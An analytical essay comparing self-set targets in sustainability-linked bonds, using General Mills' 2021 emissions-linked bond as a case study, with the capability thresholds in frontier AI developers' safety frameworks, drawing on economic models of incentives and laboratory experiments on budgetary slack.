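# Self-chosen safety metrics: evidence from sustainability-linked finance and frontier AI safety frameworks

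## How companies set their own targets, in bonds and in AI safety

A self-chosen target is a performance standard that a company sets for itself and that others later use to judge it. The company decides what to measure, what baseline to use, what level to reach and what evidence will show whether it met the target. Such targets are common in corporate climate policy, and since 2018 some companies have borrowed money on terms that depend on whether they meet them. Since 2023 the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which the industry calls "frontier" models, have done something similar for safety by publishing policies on how dangerous a model may become before they must protect it better or stop.

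There are good reasons to let companies write these terms. They know their own factories and models better than outsiders do, and in both fields they started before binding rules existed. But a company that sets its own standard gains from a lenient one. Bonds show more clearly than AI safety policies whether companies take advantage of this, because a bond has a price, a numerical target and a deadline, which AI safety policies mostly lack.

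### The General Mills bond of 2021

A bond is a loan that a company divides into tradable pieces and sells to investors, who receive interest (the coupon) until the company repays them. The issuer of a green bond must spend the money on environmental projects. A sustainability-linked bond can fund anything, but its interest or repayment terms depend on whether the issuer meets a sustainability target. By November 2023, 469 issuers had sold 768 sustainability-linked bonds for $279 billion, according to *Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, a market study by Climate Bonds Initiative, an investor-focused non-profit.

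The issuer first picks a key performance indicator (KPI), the measure investors will judge it by. It then sets a target, the value the KPI must reach by a stated date, and a baseline, the starting point for measuring change. Before the bond sale, an outside reviewer paid by the issuer commonly assesses these choices in a second-party opinion. The usual penalty for missing the target is a step-up, an increase in the coupon that averages 24.8 basis points, or about a quarter of a percentage point. The International Capital Market Association, a trade body, recommends in its voluntary guidance that targets go beyond business as usual, meaning what would have happened without a target.

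General Mills, an American food company, sold a bond of this type in October 2021. General Mills' *Form 8-K* (2021), a filing with the US securities regulator, lists a size of $500 million, a coupon of 2.25% and repayment in 2031. The KPI was the company's Scope 1 and Scope 2 greenhouse gas emissions. Scope 1 covers what a company emits directly, mostly by burning fuel, and Scope 2 covers what its suppliers emit to produce the electricity and heat it buys. General Mills committed to cutting the combined total by 21% between 2020 and the end of its 2025 fiscal year, on 25 May 2025. If it failed, the coupon would rise by 0.25 percentage points from April 2026.

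That penalty comes to $1.25 million a year, or just under $7 million over the remaining life of the bond. Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers (2024), in *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds*, compared it with the $430.9 million that General Mills paid in interest in 2021. Including the penalty on a separate sustainability-linked loan, they found that missing both targets would raise the company's interest bill by only 0.52%, too little to matter to a firm of that size.

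The choice of KPI deserves as much attention as the penalty. The bond's KPI covered only Scope 1 and 2 emissions, which made up about 4% of the company's total, according to ISS ESG's *Second Party Opinion (SPO)* (2021). The other 96% was Scope 3, which includes emissions from farms, suppliers, hauliers and customers. General Mills explained that accounting methods for Scope 3 measures such as regenerative agriculture were still in development, while Scope 1 and 2 had settled rules and were within its control. The difficulty is real, but the company already had a public goal of cutting emissions across its whole value chain by 30% by 2030, and General Mills (2021) presented the bond to investors as a step towards that goal. The company was therefore willing to measure Scope 3 for a goal that didn't affect its interest payments, but excluded it from the bond target that did.

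### One end point, three percentages

The opinion lists Scope 1 and 2 emissions of 0.88 million tonnes in 2018, 0.71 million in 2019 and 0.75 million in 2020. The target was 0.59 million tonnes, so the percentage cut promised depends on which year is the baseline.

| Baseline year | Emissions (million tonnes) | Cut needed to reach 0.59 | Where a 21% cut would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.88 | 33% | 0.70 |
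| 2019 | 0.71 | 17% | 0.56 |
| 2020 | 0.75 | 21% | 0.59 |

An early baseline year with high emissions can therefore make a target look more ambitious than it is. If the final emissions level is fixed, the high baseline raises the advertised percentage cut without requiring any further reduction. If the percentage is fixed, the company can emit more and still meet the target. A 21% cut from 2018 would have allowed General Mills to emit 0.70 million tonnes, and its emissions had already fallen to 0.71 million in 2019.

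The company did neither. It chose 2020, and the reason on record is that this was the latest year with data. A company that wanted a more impressive headline could have advertised a cut of a third with a different baseline. The bond's baseline therefore shows no sign of gaming, although the example shows how much the choice of baseline can change the advertised cut.

ISS ESG rated General Mills's target "less ambitious" than past performance because it calculated that emissions had fallen by 7.7% a year between 2018 and 2020 and would need to fall by only 4.7% a year to reach the target. At the earlier pace, the company would have reached its target of 0.59 million tonnes in 2023, two years early. But three years of data are a weak basis for a trend. Emissions fell by 19% in 2019 and then rose by nearly 6% in 2020, so an analyst who started from 2019 would have seen rising emissions and a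 target that required the company to reverse the rise.

The reviewer found the target ambitious by two other measures. General Mills was one of only 19 food companies, in a group of 212, whose climate targets the Science Based Targets initiative had approved after checking them against the Paris climate agreement. The reviewer also wrote that the target's annual cut of 4.7% exceeded the 4.2% the initiative required. But the target only met that minimum, because a 21% cut over five years is exactly 4.2% of the 2020 level each year. The 4.7% figure comes from expressing the cut as a share of the previous year's total, which shrinks over time.

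General Mills' *Global Responsibility Report 2026* (2026) puts Scope 1 and 2 emissions for fiscal 2025 at 355,000 tonnes, 55% below the 2020 baseline. The target was a 21% cut. The fall came from Scope 2, which covers purchased energy such as electricity. Scope 2 emissions fell from 461,000 tonnes to 16,000, while Scope 1 rose slightly from 332,000 to 339,000. Renewable power certificates covered 98% of the company's electricity use. Most of them came from virtual power purchase agreements, in which a buyer guarantees a wind or solar farm a price and receives its certificates without taking delivery of the power.

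Much of this was under way before the sale. The second-party opinion of September 2021 already mentions two wind agreements. General Mills' *Global Responsibility 2022* (2022) reports that renewable sources supplied 63% of the company's electricity in fiscal 2021, which ended in May, more than four months before investors bought the bond. The company also charted Scope 1 and 2 emissions of about 0.6 million tonnes for that year. It was close to 0.59 million and may already have reached it, since the charted figure is rounded.

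The bond may still have had an effect, since long power contracts cost money and the reviewer expected the target to need further capital, but nobody can observe what General Mills would have done without it. ESG Dive (2026) reported that the broader KPI, emissions across the value chain, was 14% below its baseline in fiscal 2025, compared with 19% below the year before. A straight line to the 30% goal for 2030 passes through 15% in 2025. The company would have missed a bond target set on that line by one percentage point, though it might have tried harder with interest at stake.

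### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and how it addresses those risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's comparison of the texts, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

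Most frontier AI safety frameworks start from a threat model, a plausible route from an AI system to a catastrophe. The most common involve help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its "High" threshold for biology at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. This threshold also has a baseline, which is what novices could do with the tools available in 2021.

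Testers then evaluate the model by giving it questions and tasks, or by measuring uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than without it. For example, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with uplift trials on novices, a test of whether the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of biology questions. Someone then has to decide whether the results show that the model has crossed a threshold. The trigger condition consists of the evidence and the decision that count as a crossing.

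Crossing a capability threshold triggers safeguards. Some restrict what users can get out of the model, and others protect its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, from theft. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" threshold must have adequate safeguards before release, and one at the more severe "Critical" threshold must also have them during development. Many frameworks provide for halting release or development if safeguards fall short. Of the twelve policies, nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting release and eight for halting development. All twelve had provisions for changing the policy.

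Developers could have expressed their thresholds in other units. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares several. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A direct limit on risk, such as aviation's accepted probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, would be the most meaningful, but AI lacks the long records and well-understood failures that aviation uses to calculate it. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two. The brief lists how to determine that a model has crossed one as an open question.

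### The Seoul commitments

Governments could have set the thresholds themselves but left them to the companies. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

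The phrase does not specify who decides what is intolerable. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, took it to mean that each company decides for itself. The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), supports that reading. Companies should define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They must explain how they arrived at the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations and make it possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. They may also change their approach if they publish their reasons. The text does not provide for any body to approve thresholds or any penalty for ignoring them.

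At the same summit, twenty-seven nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The nations planned to develop proposals, while the companies had until early 2025 to publish their own thresholds. California has since required large developers by law to have frameworks, but the developers still set their own thresholds.

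### Ambition gaming

Ambition gaming means choosing a metric, target, baseline or trigger so that it looks demanding but requires little change. The term describes a pattern, which does not by itself prove intent. In AI frameworks, the choices of threshold, baseline and trigger condition matter most, and each has a counterpart in sustainability-linked bonds.

| Choice | General Mills bond | OpenAI's framework, biological threats |
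|---|---|---|
| Target or threshold | 21% cut in Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Meaningful help to novices |
| Baseline | Emissions in 2020 | Tools available in 2021 |
| Trigger condition | Missed target, or no published verification or notice of success | The company's own capability evaluations and its judgement of them |
| Consequence | Coupon rises by 0.25 points | Safeguards before release |

A lenient bond target is close to the issuer's current performance, because the issuer wants to reach it. An AI developer would rather not cross its threshold, since crossing it brings expense and delay, so a lenient threshold is one far beyond what its models can currently do. A threshold that describes something terrible can therefore sound severe but may not constrain any developer for years.

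Ambition gaming differs from manipulating the measurement after a target is set because it doesn't require false numbers. A company manipulates the measurement when it under-reports its emissions or tests a model in a way that hides its abilities. Auditors verified General Mills' emissions, but this did not show whether 21% was a hard target or whether 4% of the footprint was the right share to count.

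Honest caution is hard to distinguish from evasion, because a developer that writes a vague or distant threshold may simply not know where the danger starts. Experts disagree about where AI thresholds belong. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found them divided on how to set the various kinds and on the role of computing power, which some valued as easy to verify and others dismissed as easy to game. A careful developer is more likely to explain its choice and state what evidence would change it, but even then its motive remains a guess. Evidence can more often settle the separate question of whether the target is easy to meet.

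### Four tests of an easy target

The simplest test of a target is whether the company has already met it when announcing it. The Climate Bonds Initiative found some bond issuers that had, and others whose targets were only slightly better than the baseline. General Mills was at or close to its target in 2021. The AI equivalent is a threshold that requires only safeguards the developer already has.

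A target can also lie on the existing trend, so that the company will reach it by carrying on as before. Feldhütter and colleagues define business as usual as the continuation of a KPI's historical path, and by that measure most issuers can expect to meet their targets. The measure is less reliable when the history is short, and many bonds have only three or four annual figures. For AI, the relevant trend is the growth of model capabilities. How soon a threshold forces a decision depends on whether the next model will probably cross it or whether it is several generations away.

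If the penalty is small, a company can afford to miss its target, even if the target itself is hard. But a public failure may also damage the company's reputation, which could hurt it more than an extra quarter-point of interest on one bond. AI frameworks carry no interest penalty. A developer that follows its framework accepts delays and extra safeguards, while one that departs from it may face only criticism.

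Finally, a company may be able to redefine its target. General Mills reserved the right to exclude the effects of large acquisitions and changes in law from its calculation. It has also restated its 2020 emissions from 747,000 tonnes to 793,000, in line with accounting guidance that keeps the baseline comparable as a business buys and sells factories. A 21% cut from the new baseline leaves 626,000 tonnes, compared with 590,000 from the old one. Actual emissions were 355,000 tonnes, so the change made no difference, but in a close case it could have determined the coupon. AI developers have more freedom, since they can rewrite the whole framework. A revision can tighten a threshold or loosen it, so judging an update clause requires knowing which kind of changes the company made and how close a model was to the threshold at the time.

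## What economic theory predicts about self-chosen targets

A penalty can change a company's behaviour only if it costs more than the work needed to avoid it. Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, turned this idea into a formal condition. In their model, a company sells a bond and its manager then decides whether to make an effort, such as installing cleaner equipment, at a cost of f. Without the effort, the company reaches its target with probability p₀. With it, the probability rises to p₁. A company that misses pays investors a penalty of G one period later. If the interest rate for that period is R, effort pays only when

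G × (p₁ − p₀) ÷ (1 + R) > f

The left-hand side is the penalty, in today's money, that the company can expect to avoid by trying. It depends on the size of the penalty and how much difference the effort makes. Trying avoids no penalty if the company will reach its target anyway or miss it whatever it does.

Investors who care about the environment don't change the condition for the manager to make an effort. They may pay more for the bond if they expect an effort, but the company receives that money at the sale and keeps it whether or not the manager tries. The condition also stays the same if the bond lowers the interest rate for success instead of raising it for failure. If the penalty is too small, the manager does nothing, and an investor who cares only about money should value the bond more highly because it will probably pay the extra interest.

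### The General Mills penalty as an incentive

The penalty for General Mills would have been just under $7 million, spread over the five and a half years from April 2026. Discounted at the bond's 2.25% coupon rate, it was worth about $5.8 million when the company sold the bond. The table shows the most a company would spend to avoid a penalty of that size. The probabilities are hypothetical because nobody outside General Mills knows the real ones.

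| Chance of success without effort | Chance with effort | Most the effort is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $5.8 million |
| 50% | 90% | $2.3 million |
| 80% | 100% | $1.2 million |
| 95% | 100% | $0.3 million |

The penalty can also be judged per tonne of emissions cut. A 21% cut from 747,000 tonnes is about 157,000 tonnes a year. If General Mills had to sustain that cut for the five and a half years of higher interest, it would have avoided about $8 in extra interest for each tonne. By comparison, the chemicals company Dow assumes a carbon price of $50 to $102 a tonne in its planning, according to Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026) in *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*. But the bond tested emissions in a single year. A company that could cut them for that year alone would avoid about $44 a tonne, so the incentive for a temporary cut is much stronger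 than for a lasting one.

The step-up gave no financial incentive to cut emissions by more than 21%, yet General Mills (2026) reported a cut of 55%. Part of the excess may come from the size of power contracts, because a company can't buy exactly the reduction it needs. The company also had reasons beyond the bond to cut emissions. According to ISS ESG, it had already committed to cutting Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 42% between 2020 and 2030. The bond target was half that reduction in half the time, so meeting it required nothing beyond the existing plan.

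Berrada and colleagues' condition leaves out the damage that publicly missing a target could do to a company's reputation, so a small coupon penalty is weak evidence that the target has no effect. They concluded from issuers' later emissions that the average bond does meet the condition, although companies may also issue such bonds when they already plan to cut emissions.

### Private information and signalling

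The company knows much more than investors about what effort would cost and how likely it is to meet the target without making that effort. General Mills gave its reviewer three years of emissions data, but its managers also knew their factory plans and power contracts. Among the factors that would help it reach the target, the company listed more renewable infrastructure and government support, neither of which requires any effort from General Mills. A company that expects such help can choose a target that looks uncertain to investors but that its own managers are nearly certain it will meet.

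Committed companies would like to distinguish themselves from uncommitted ones. Economists call an action a signal if it reveals a hidden quality, and a signal works only if those without the quality would find it too expensive to copy. A hard target might therefore signal commitment, because an uncommitted company would not want to pay to reach it.

Berrada and colleagues found that this works only in limited circumstances. Investors pay a premium for the environmental benefit they expect. If that premium covers the cost of the improvement, every company gains from issuing the bond, and investors can't tell which ones are committed. A committed company stands out only if the improvement costs it more than the premium. Investors who are willing to pay more therefore weaken the signal, and some of their money may simply enrich shareholders. They suggest that companies could reduce such transfers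 by disclosing the cost of the improvement before selling the bond.

Their analysis of signalling assumes a penalty large enough to make every issuer try to meet its target. With a smaller one, an uncommitted company can copy a hard target and miss it, so a hard target is a credible signal only if the penalty is large enough to deter imitators. If investors accepted a coupon 0.1 percentage points lower on a bond like General Mills's, the issuer would save $5 million in interest over ten years. An imitator with a 60% chance of missing the target would expect to pay $4.1 million in penalties, which is less than it would save.

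### The ratchet effect

A company may also hold back because good results raise expectations. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed incentives when planners base future targets partly on current performance. An enterprise that does well earns a reward but then faces a harder target, so it may choose to do less than it could. Bhaskar (2014), in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, recounts how prominent the problem was in Soviet planning. It also arises in capitalist firms. Employers raise sales quotas after good years, and workplace studies have found workers agreeing to limit output and punishing colleagues who produced more.

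Outside reviewers can create a similar incentive without a planner by comparing a self-chosen target with the company's record, as ISS ESG did for General Mills. Suppose the company's emissions had fallen only from 0.88 million tonnes to 0.85 million by 2020. Its past pace would have been 1.7% a year instead of 7.7%, and a 21% cut by 2025 would have looked like a sharp acceleration. The target would have earned a better mark on this measure, even though it would have left emissions at 0.67 million tonnes instead of 0.59 million.

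Survey evidence weakens the case that managers hold back for fear of harder targets. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2024) used nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 to study senior managers. Companies did raise targets after good performance, but the managers then found their targets easier, so the paper rejects the ratchet effect for this group. A target can therefore rise every year without becoming more difficult. The pattern of higher but easier targets was stronger where successful managers had more private information about future performance and where long-term commitments were more credible.

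A company that sets its own target can also lower it. Aldy and colleagues compiled the targets of nearly 3,000 listed US companies and found that 83% of those with an emissions target had revised one before its deadline. About 42% of the revisions made the target less ambitious, and 15% made it more ambitious.

### Targets that forestall regulation

Companies may adopt a voluntary target to avoid a stricter compulsory one. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this as a contest between an industry and consumers who could campaign for a law. Campaigning is expensive, so companies can deter it by improving enough that a law is no longer worth campaigning for. Consistent with the model, companies reduced their releases of toxic chemicals as membership of conservation groups, the paper's measure of the threat of regulation, grew.

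In this theory, voluntary action does reduce pollution, but companies cut only enough to prevent a law, which may be less than solving the problem would require. In an earlier version of the paper, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) also derived conditions under which self-regulation makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

Small voluntary steps may be enough to reduce demand for a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less likely to seek much stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. In the 1990s, the Edison Electric Institute, a trade association of US utilities, openly presented its members' voluntary emission goals as a reason not to regulate.

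Companies may also have to satisfy audiences with conflicting priorities. Aldy and colleagues suggest that a large percentage cut from a high baseline could please people who want environmental benefits and reassure those worried about cost. They leave this idea for further research and have not shown that companies choose baselines for this reason.

### Why outsiders can't see business as usual

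Aldy and colleagues use a diagram to show why it is hard to tell whether a target changes anything. The horizontal axis shows a company's emissions, which would be 100 tonnes if it made no effort to cut them. The vertical axis shows the cost of cutting one more tonne. The company makes the cheapest cuts first, so this cost rises as emissions fall from 100 tonnes towards zero. If the company pays a carbon price, it cuts emissions until the next tonne would cost more to cut than to emit.

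Suppose a company emits 100 tonnes. The first tonne costs $1 to cut, and each further tonne costs $1 more than the last. If the carbon price is $30, the company cuts 30 tonnes and emits 70. It can then announce a voluntary target of 70 tonnes without cutting any more.

A second company has the same costs but pays no carbon price. It values each tonne of reduction at $30, perhaps because green products sell better or skilled staff prefer to work for a greener company. It also cuts its emissions to 70 tonnes, spending $450 to do so, but no policy made it spend that money. A third company might reach 70 tonnes without doing anything, because its local power grid became cleaner.

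An outsider can see the carbon price and a company's final emissions, but only the company knows its cost curve and what it would have emitted without any effort. Someone who compares the first two companies without this information could conclude that carbon pricing has no effect, because the company without a carbon price emits just as little. The same comparison could suggest that voluntary targets have no effect. To measure what a target achieved, researchers must estimate what would have happened without it. This is difficult because companies that volunteer for targets differ from those that don't.

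### From reaching a target to crossing a threshold

AI developers have the opposite incentives to bond issuers, because ordinary progress brings an issuer closer to a target it wants to reach but brings a developer closer to a threshold it would rather not cross. An easy threshold is therefore one that the next few models will not cross, or one that imposes little burden on the developer when crossed.

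A small model shows when a developer would prefer such a threshold. It is only an illustration, and the figures are invented. Crossing the threshold obliges the developer to spend k on safeguards and delays. The safeguards reduce the probability of a disaster by r, and a disaster would cost the developer L. The developer benefits from having to install them only if

r × L > k

Suppose the safeguards cost $200 million and reduce the probability of a disaster by one percentage point. If a disaster would cost the developer $10 billion, the safeguards save it an expected $100 million, so it loses $100 million by crossing the threshold. But if the disaster would cost society as a whole $100 billion, the safeguards are worth $1 billion to society. The developer therefore has a financial reason to avoid safeguards whose benefit to society exceeds their cost.

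A developer can reduce its expected loss from crossing a threshold by setting the threshold high. If crossing would cost it $100 million, an 80% chance that its models will cross in the next few years means an expected loss of $80 million, while a 10% chance means $10 million. Vague wording can have the same effect, because the developer can wait for the test results before deciding whether they count as a crossing. The developer can also tie the threshold to safeguards it already has. Crossing then adds almost no cost, and announcing it may even benefit the developer by making it look careful.

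Once a model has crossed the threshold, the developer will keep its promise if the expected savings from the safeguards, plus the cost of being caught breaking the promise, exceed the cost of the safeguards. In the example, breaking the promise would have to cost more than $100 million in lost customers, departing staff, legal penalties or other harm. The step-up in a bond contract also makes it costly to miss a target, but its size is known in advance.

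This also limits what a strict framework can signal about its developer. On the day of publication, a careless developer can easily copy a careful one's thresholds. Those thresholds become a burden only when a model comes close to one, and by then the developer may have revised the framework.

### Where the analogy weakens

AI safety frameworks have no coupon tied to their thresholds, which removes the financial penalty for crossing one but also part of the motive for gaming them. Bond issuers may receive cheaper debt in return for a target that requires no extra effort. No lender offers AI developers a lower interest rate for setting a threshold, although developers may gain public trust or more lenient regulation. Outsiders also have no market price from which to infer how likely investors think it is that a threshold will be crossed.

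The science is also less settled for AI. General Mills could calculate how many tonnes of emissions a wind contract would save, while an AI developer may set a threshold in the wrong place by honest mistake. But even if the developer and outsiders start out equally uncertain, the developer can still come to know more than they do. In Bhaskar's model, an employer and a worker are equally unsure how difficult a job is. If the worker secretly makes less effort, the employer sees poor results and concludes that the job is hard. Similarly, a developer that tests its AI model half-heartedly may lead others to believe that the model is less capable than it is, because only the developer knows how hard it tried.

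Developers also have more to lose from failure than most bond issuers. General Mills bears only a tiny share of the climate damage from its emissions, but an AI disaster could ruin the company responsible or kill its staff. If the loss to the developer in the example were $30 billion instead of $10 billion, the safeguards would save it an expected $300 million and cost $200 million. It would then want a strict threshold even if nobody else asked for one. But if rivals were likely to release equally dangerous models, one developer's safeguards might reduce the probability of disaster by only 0.3 percentage points. The expected saving would fall to $90 million, and the developer would again prefer to avoid the safeguards.

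### What each explanation predicts

If bond issuers game their targets, most targets should be no more ambitious than the existing trend, and issuers should rarely miss them. Their emissions should fall no faster than those of similar companies without such bonds. If the bonds reflect real commitment, issuers should cut emissions faster than similar companies, and some should miss their targets because the targets were difficult. A high success rate alone can't distinguish gaming from commitment, since committed companies can also reach their targets.

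For AI frameworks, the evidence to look for is how developers behave as their models approach a threshold.

| Evidence | If developers game their thresholds | If developers are careful but uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Position of thresholds | Beyond the next few models | Some close to current models, with a safety margin |
| Wording | Stays vague as knowledge improves | Becomes more precise as knowledge improves |
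| Unclear test results | Developer treats the threshold as not crossed | Developer applies safeguards until it can rule out a crossing |
| Timing of announced crossings | Only when safeguards are ready | Sometimes earlier, followed by a delay |
| Revisions | Mostly looser, shortly before a crossing | In both directions, with evidence for the change |

If developers mainly want to forestall regulation, their frameworks should become stricter when legislation looks likely and weaker when the threat recedes. Developers should also prefer commitments that the whole industry joins.

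A vague threshold in a developer's first framework fits either column of the table, because nobody had much experience to draw on. If the threshold is still vague several models later, after the developer has run many tests, it is better evidence of gaming.

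## Laboratory experiments on people who set their own targets

Outsiders can't see what a company could have achieved, but in a laboratory, accounting researchers can measure what people are able to do and compare it with the targets they propose. Researchers can also change one condition, such as the pay rule, for some participants chosen at random. If the two groups' targets differ by more than chance would explain, the change caused the difference.

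Most of these experiments measure budgetary slack, which is how far the target, or budget, that a person proposes falls below what they expect to achieve. A worker who expects to make 20 units and proposes a target of 15 has built in 25% slack.

### A task where the best target was zero

In *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack*, Stevens (2002) had 52 accounting students use a key to turn two-digit numbers into letters. Every six correct letters counted as one unit. Before each three-minute round, each student chose a budget, then earned $1.35 plus five cents for every unit above it. Students could earn the most by setting a budget of zero. Researchers call this kind of pay slack-inducing because a lower budget brings a larger bonus.

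By the fifth and last round, the students were producing about 15 units each. At that output, a student would earn $2.10 with a budget of zero and $1.35 with an accurate one. The students' budgets were on average 41% below their expected output, which Stevens estimated from the two previous rounds. A student who made 15 units with that much slack would have earned about $1.66, giving up 44 of the 75 cents they could have gained by budgeting zero.

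Students varied widely around the average. In every round, some built in as much slack as they could and others as little as possible. They all knew from the instructions that the fictional company wanted budgets that matched their forecasts, but they were free to choose any level.

Earlier experiments had found less slack. According to Stevens, participants in a 1988 study by Waller set their budgets at about 80% of estimated performance, even though they too would have earned the most with a budget of zero. Waller's experimenters counted each person's output, which may have embarrassed people into honesty. Stevens used private cubicles, computers without a network and identification numbers instead of names. The higher slack in his study fits that explanation, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

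### Pay that rewards an accurate target

A truth-inducing pay scheme gives people a financial reason to propose what they expect to achieve. *Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack* (Hobson, Mellon and Stevens, 2011) compared the original 52 students with another 52 who did the same task under such a scheme. The second group earned ten cents for each unit in the budget and five cents for each unit above it, but lost 15 cents for each unit they fell short. The table shows what a student who made 15 units would have earned.

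| Budget | Slack-inducing pay | Truth-inducing pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.10 | $0.75 |
| 9 | $1.65 | $1.20 |
| 15 | $1.35 | $1.50 |
| 18 | $1.35 | $1.35 |

Under truth-inducing pay, adding a unit to the budget raises earnings by five cents if the student can produce it, because a budgeted unit earns ten cents and a surplus unit earns five. Adding a unit the student can't produce lowers earnings by five cents. Average slack was 3.6% under this scheme and 41.1% under the other. Students were randomly assigned to the schemes, so the pay rule caused the difference.

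The effect of the pay scheme on slack depends on whether the superior knows how much the subordinate can produce. Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) varied both. Slack was significantly lower under truth-inducing pay when only the subordinate had this information, but similar under both schemes when the superior had it too. Private information therefore lets subordinates build in slack, and the pay scheme determines whether they earn more by doing so.

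According to Stevens, Young (1985) found that private information had no significant direct effect on slack, but that people felt more pressure to be truthful when their superior knew their ability. Those who felt more pressure built in less slack. Waller found that truth-inducing pay reduced slack only among people who were indifferent to risk. A cautious person may still propose a low budget under such a scheme, because they could be penalized for falling short of an accurate one.

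In a 1991 experiment that Stevens describes, Chow and colleagues barred people from proposing budgets below a floor based on their past performance. This simpler remedy reduced slack as effectively as truth-inducing pay. Reviewers apply a looser version of this rule when they compare a bond target with a company's record, though the ratchet effect could weaken it over time.

Hobson and colleagues note that companies rarely use truth-inducing pay, and a typical sustainability-linked bond doesn't resemble it either. General Mills would have faced the same step-up for missing a 10% cut as for missing a 30% cut, so the contract gave it no reward for choosing the harder target. But Stevens's students gained from every unit of slack, down to a budget of zero. A bond issuer gains nothing from more slack once the target is safe, so the bond's terms encourage a comfortable margin rather than the lowest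 possible target.

### Honesty and the appearance of honesty

To find out why people take less money than they could, Stevens varied what the manager, played by the experimenter, could see. Slack averaged 36% when the manager saw each student's budget and previous output, 26% when he saw only the budget and 60% when he saw neither. Only the difference between 26% and 60% was statistically significant. Hiding both from the manager seems to have increased slack, but there is no sign that showing him previous output as well as the budget reduced it.

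After the last round, the students rated how much they had cared about the manager's opinion of their budgets. The average fell from 4.5 out of 7 when he saw everything to 2.8 when he saw nothing. Their belief that a budget far below the forecast would be unethical barely changed, at 4.9 and 4.6. Students who gave higher ratings on either question built in less slack. But because they answered after setting their budgets, some may have chosen answers that justified what they had done.

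Even with complete privacy, average slack stayed well below 100%. But it was still rising because more students moved to the maximum each round, so a longer experiment might have ended with less restraint.

The same conflict arises in experiments on cost reports, where a manager who knows a project's true cost can overstate it and keep the difference. Hobson and colleagues report that Evans, Hannan, Krishnan and Moser (2001) found that people gave up money to make honest or partly honest reports, and did not lie more when lying paid more. *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, by contrast, reports that stronger incentive pay made people's reports less truthful. Honest colleagues made people more truthful, but this effect was weaker when the incentives were strong. More effective auditing had no significant effect. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether people stay honest when the stakes are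 high.

People may also be partly honest only to look honest. In *Honest Lies*, people predicted die rolls and later reported the results themselves. They could have earned more by choosing predictions to fit the lies they were going to tell. Most didn't, although many clearly lied about the rolls afterwards. *Honest Lies* concludes that 95% of participants would pay to look honest but only 44% had an intrinsic preference for honesty. Once people had made themselves look honest, they cheated as much as they could.

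This leaves two explanations for moderate slack. Some people dislike misstating what they can do, while others want a target that a superior will believe. Both groups propose more than the minimum, so an outsider can't tell them apart from the target alone. Companies that can choose an easy target therefore may not choose the easiest one, but a somewhat ambitious target is weak evidence of good faith.

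### When the superior can refuse

The superior in Stevens's experiment had to accept any budget a student proposed. *Who's the Boss?*, a review of budgeting experiments, treats the superior's role as a basic difference between them. It distinguishes superiors who accept every budget, those who apply a fixed contract designed to be optimal, and those played by participants who make their own decisions.

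Schatzberg and Stevens (2008), in *Public and Private Forms of Opportunism within the Organization*, tested what happens when a real person can reject a proposed budget. They paired 96 MBA students, one as producer and the other as manager. The producer proposed a budget and secretly chose high or low effort, which yielded an average of eight or six units. Producers earned 60 cents plus five cents for each unit above the budget, minus the cost of their effort. Everyone played both roles over at least 40 rounds.

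When managers had to accept every budget, slack averaged 82% in the students' first turn as producers and 91% in their second, about twice the level in the earlier study. The instructions this time did not ask for truthful budgets, and students had seen other people's low budgets while playing the manager. Schatzberg and Stevens suggest that seeing those budgets turned high slack into a social norm. If so, companies may be less reluctant to publish weak targets when everyone else in their industry does.

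When managers could reject a budget, slack fell to about 40%. If a manager rejected the budget, each side received 50 cents for the round. With low effort from the producer, a budget of four units also gave the manager an expected 50 cents, so a purely selfish manager would reject anything lower but had no reason to reject four. That budget contains 33% slack, so the veto reduced slack to roughly the level at which rejecting a budget stopped benefiting the manager. Investors can also refuse a bond with a weak target, but refusing helps them only if they have something better to buy. The Seoul commitments gave nobody a comparable veto over an AI developer's thresholds.

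Some managers accepted more slack than they had to, and on average they received more effort in return. Managers' expected pay was 59 cents a round, compared with 50 cents if both sides had acted purely in their own interest. Slack can therefore be part of a bargain, and a superior who eliminates it may lose effort that is harder to observe.

A superior's right to reject a budget can also change how people think about honesty. Hobson and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Rankin and colleagues in which subordinates had to state their costs as a fact. This requirement did not reduce slack when the superior could reject the budget, perhaps because both sides saw the exchange as a negotiation.

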